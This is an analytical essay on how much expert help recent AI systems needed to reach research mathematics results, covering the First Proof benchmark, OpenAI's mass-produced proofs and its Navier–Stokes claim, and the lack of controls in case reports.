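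The physicist Alex Lupsasca had recently found the symmetries (the transformations that turn one solution into another) of an equation for waves around a rotating black hole. He asked GPT-5 Pro, which did not have access to that work, for the equation's symmetries. After just over five minutes, it wrongly answered that there were none. In a new conversation, he first asked about the same equation in flat space, without a black hole, and it answered correctly after ten and a half minutes. He then repeated the original question, and it gave the right answer after 18 minutes.

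Neither question mentioned a symmetry, but choosing the warm-up took expertise, since Lupsasca knew that the two equations had the same symmetry structure. He concludes that the model needed the warm-up. That may be right, but the successful conversation also used about 5.5 times as much thinking time as the failed attempt, and one failure doesn't rule out that GPT-5 Pro could solve the problem half the time without help. Lupsasca published the log of the successful conversation, so others can compare results with the warm-up to several new attempts without it.

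The immunologist Derya Unutmaz showed GPT-5 Pro unpublished data about immune cells. The model correctly predicted that a brief chemical treatment would make engineered versions of the cells better at killing cancer cells. His laboratory had already confirmed this in unpublished work, so the model couldn't have looked it up. But it predicted only that an effect would increase, which a guess would often get right. Its explanation of the original data is more impressive, if it is correct, because there were many more ways to get it wrong.

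### Two hours with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro

In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) reports a result to which his own mathematical input was "zero". The result concerns the sums formed by adding h numbers from a set of k whole numbers, with repeats allowed. The number of distinct sums depends on the set. The mathematician Mel Nathanson had asked how large the members must be allowed to get for such sets to produce every possible number of distinct sums.

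Nathanson had shown that, for sums of two, members up to 2ᵏ − 1 are enough. After 17 minutes, ChatGPT lowered this limit to roughly k² by replacing the powers of 2 in Nathanson's construction with a well-known set that serves the same purpose more efficiently.

The general case was harder. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had a method that worked for any h but needed members that grew exponentially with k. Gowers asked ChatGPT to improve it.

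| Request | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Improve Rajagopal's bound | 16 min 41 s | Growth exponential in about √k |
| Write it up | 47 min 39 s | A preprint |
| Try for a bound that is a power of k | 13 min 33 s | A promising argument with some statements to check |
| Check them | 9 min 12 s | The checks succeeded |
| Write it up | 31 min 40 s | A preprint proving the new bound |

The five replies took just under two hours, about two-thirds of which went to the write-up. Rajagopal read the final preprint and judged it almost certainly correct. He said the first improvement was routine, but that he would have been very proud to think of the idea behind the second after a week or two.

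Rajagopal's sets contained runs of powers such as 1, 4, 16 and 64. Four copies of any member add up to the next one, and each such coincidence reduces the number of distinct sums. A mathematician can use these coincidences to adjust that number, but the powers grow exponentially. ChatGPT instead started with numbers that have almost no coincidences among their sums, then added four times each number to the set. A set of the same size built this way has about half as many useful coincidences, but its members can be far smaller.

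The model had mathematical help, even if Gowers contributed none. Its proof follows Rajagopal's paper closely, with the new sets in place of the old ones. Rajagopal writes that he asked ChatGPT, through Gowers, whether there were sets that behaved like his runs of powers but had much smaller members. He didn't know whether such sets existed, so he couldn't have revealed the construction. But in asking, he identified exactly what was missing from the proof, and First Proof's definition of autonomy rules out help in isolating the core of a problem.

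ChatGPT had made its own suggestions for improving the bound, so it might have reached the same question without help. Gowers's post links to the preprints and describes each request, but a reader would need the exact wording of the third request to see how much of Rajagopal's question it contained.

### First Proof's first batch

First Proof, by Abouzaid and colleagues, was designed to test how well AI systems solve research problems "without an expert in the loop". On 5 February 2026 they posted ten questions and kept their own proofs, each about five pages or less, encrypted for about a week. AI systems could search the internet freely because the answers had never appeared there.

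The ten questions were meant to have no publicly available proofs, but Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that a nearly identical proof for the ninth already existed and that an archived website contained a sketch of a proof for the first. In the organisers' own tests, models produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. The models failed on the first question even though a sketch was available.

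The rules barred human mathematical input and prodding, according to Howlett. But anyone could take part, using any system, and the organisers could not watch the conversations. They asked participants to share complete transcripts if possible. Abouzaid and colleagues later wrote that they had not enforced rules about how people engaged with the problems or graded the solutions, and they listed the systems' autonomy as "not verified". Several submissions seem to have come from week-long dialogues between people and models.

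In the best-known case, OpenAI reports in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. OpenAI describes this human input as limited supervision, but the mathematician Michael Harris calls it "strictly against the rules" in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*.

Such a suggestion can help a great deal even if it contains no new mathematics. If only one of five strategies can work and the model would otherwise pick one at random, telling it which to retry makes it five times as likely to use the right one on its next attempt.

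OpenAI's model also changed during the week because the company was still training it. It could solve the ninth and tenth questions at the start and solved at least three more as training continued. A late success could therefore come from a better model, a staff suggestion or simply another attempt. OpenAI later added an appendix of prompts meant to simulate the staff's interactions with the model, but these can't show which message came before each success.

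Human selection didn't guarantee correct answers either. OpenAI at first thought six of its proofs were probably right, but it withdrew that judgement about the second question after the organisers and others commented.

Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight of the questions, while systems built by the public solved only one beyond the two already solved in the organisers' tests. It offers several explanations for the difference, including unreleased models, better harnesses and undisclosed help from mathematicians. The results from the first batch can't distinguish between these explanations.

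### Thousands of problems, sorted afterwards

People can also stay out of the conversation and judge the results afterward, as the graders of Aletheia's answers to 700 Erdős problems did. The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* puts the share of usable answers at 6.5%, or 13 of the 200 answers that graders could settle. Those 13 successes cover 1.9% of all 700 problems.

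The graders had to read about 15 answers to find each usable one. They didn't help Aletheia find the mathematics, but without their checking, a reader would have had little reason to trust any particular answer. A later system that produced the same 13 solutions and discarded the other 187 answers itself would be far more useful, even though it solved no more problems.

OpenAI's release of October 2026 was much larger, with 722 papers in 372 groups, each about an open problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results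 came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, this is the strongest evidence so far that expert problems often need no dialogue with a person.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. The fully solved problems are about 6% of all those the model tried. Computer-checked proofs in Lean cover 42% of the results. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

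OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. The prompts matter because a Lean check doesn't show whether one of them named a method, cited the right paper or revealed that a conjecture is false, as the first prompt did in Huang's sum-product runs.

Readers could still infer something about the other 362 prompts from the ten if OpenAI had drawn them at random. If none of the ten contained a hint, readers could be 95% confident that no more than about a quarter of all the prompts did. The conclusion would be much weaker if the company had picked the ten as good examples.

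The average computing time also has exceptions. One paper proves that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, lie in a narrower strip than mathematicians had previously shown. OpenAI says it did not use its standard procedure to produce this proof, and Leech and colleagues infer that the proof took far more than three hours of computing time.

The October release includes more information about failures than OpenAI's August announcement of ten results. Willison (2026) noted that in August the company gave the cost of each success but not the number of problems on which it had spent the same money and failed. The figure of 4,000 supplies the missing information for October. The resulting success rate applies to one list of problems and would be higher for an easier list.

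### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had proved this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a project in which people contributed very little mathematics but gave the agents a good deal of direction. Staff gave some groups of agents the versions of the problem that require proving that flows stay smooth, and others the versions that require disproving it, so the prompts did not reveal the answer. They also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these in about 50 hours, showing that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without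 viscosity, can break down with no outside force.

That success led staff to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, give them the Euler proof, and switch them to a further trained version of the model. Staff later used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents and had received this kind of guidance. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version.

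OpenAI says all the mathematics in the follow-up prompts came from the agents. In a message quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says the model needed "very little human input". The staff still helped by choosing which problem and which results deserved thousands more agents, much as Ryu helped by dropping hopeless approaches.

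The 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages, about 270 each. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 48,000 per message, so most of the computation probably went into work between messages. Nobody ran the same number of agents without letting them communicate, so the project doesn't show how much the messages helped.

#### Where the method came from

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related problems, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex throughout. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they had a breakthrough on 15 August. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force. OpenAI started its own project on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two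 Millennium problems.

Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from the pair's work, and whether the drafts they had put into Codex had reached the model. In the statement Willison quotes, Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but that he got no answer when he asked about training.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. In its announcement, the company said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It later said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model, as Live Science reported in September. If so, nothing the pair wrote after their August breakthrough can have reached the model through training, though what they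 wrote in the months before might have. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) noted on 13 September that no evidence proved the pair's private work had trained the model.

OpenAI's descriptions of the proofs aren't fully consistent. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different". But according to Scientific American, Bubeck said that only the Euler proof used a totally different method, and that the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's.

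The similarity between the two teams' methods is weak evidence of a leak, because both teams had the same public source. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says that both relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose technique combines an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. The outside force in their version was too rough to meet the prize's conditions, and both teams seem to have found a way to make it smooth. OpenAI's agents could have found the technique in the stored copy of the internet they were able to read.

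The rumours may have helped even if they contained no mathematics. They suggested that current models could solve problems this difficult, and OpenAI then spent millions of dollars on the attempt. It tried all the open Millennium problems and says that the Euler result, not the rumours, led it to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. Dated prompts would help check that account, and OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of them. But even a complete transcript wouldn't show what was in the training data, so it couldn't answer Buckmaster's question about training.

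### Successes without the failures

A single success is enough to show that something is possible. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI's recent contributions to research mathematics as "an existence proof" in this sense. A good record can also show how the success happened, so that other people can try the same methods. For example, Lupsasca's warm-up question and Ryu's habit of checking arguments in a new chat are easy to test on other problems.

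A collection of successes is weak evidence of how often the method works. In the comments on Aaronson's post, Sam Hopkins describes exchanges of several rounds that began in the same way but ended in arguments with hidden errors and wasted research time. People seldom write posts about such failures, so ten enthusiastic reports could come from ten attempts or from 500.

Case reports also tend to estimate what the person would have done without the model. Aaronson thinks that he and Witteveen would have needed a week or two, and Bubeck thinks that most experts would have needed a few days to match GPT-5 Pro's improvement. These estimates help a mathematician decide whether to use a model. But the reports usually don't estimate what the model would have done alone, so they don't show whether it needed the expert's help.

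Comparing the episodes doesn't answer that question either. In 2025 Ryu had to repair GPT-5's ideas, while in 2026 Gowers mostly asked ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to continue. Models improved a great deal in between, but Gowers had also looked for problems that might not be very hard, whereas Ryu had chosen one he had previously failed to solve.

The missing control, a few fresh attempts given only the problem statement, would often have been quick to run. GPT-5's first answer to Aaronson took five minutes, so it could have made about six fresh attempts in the time the conversation took.
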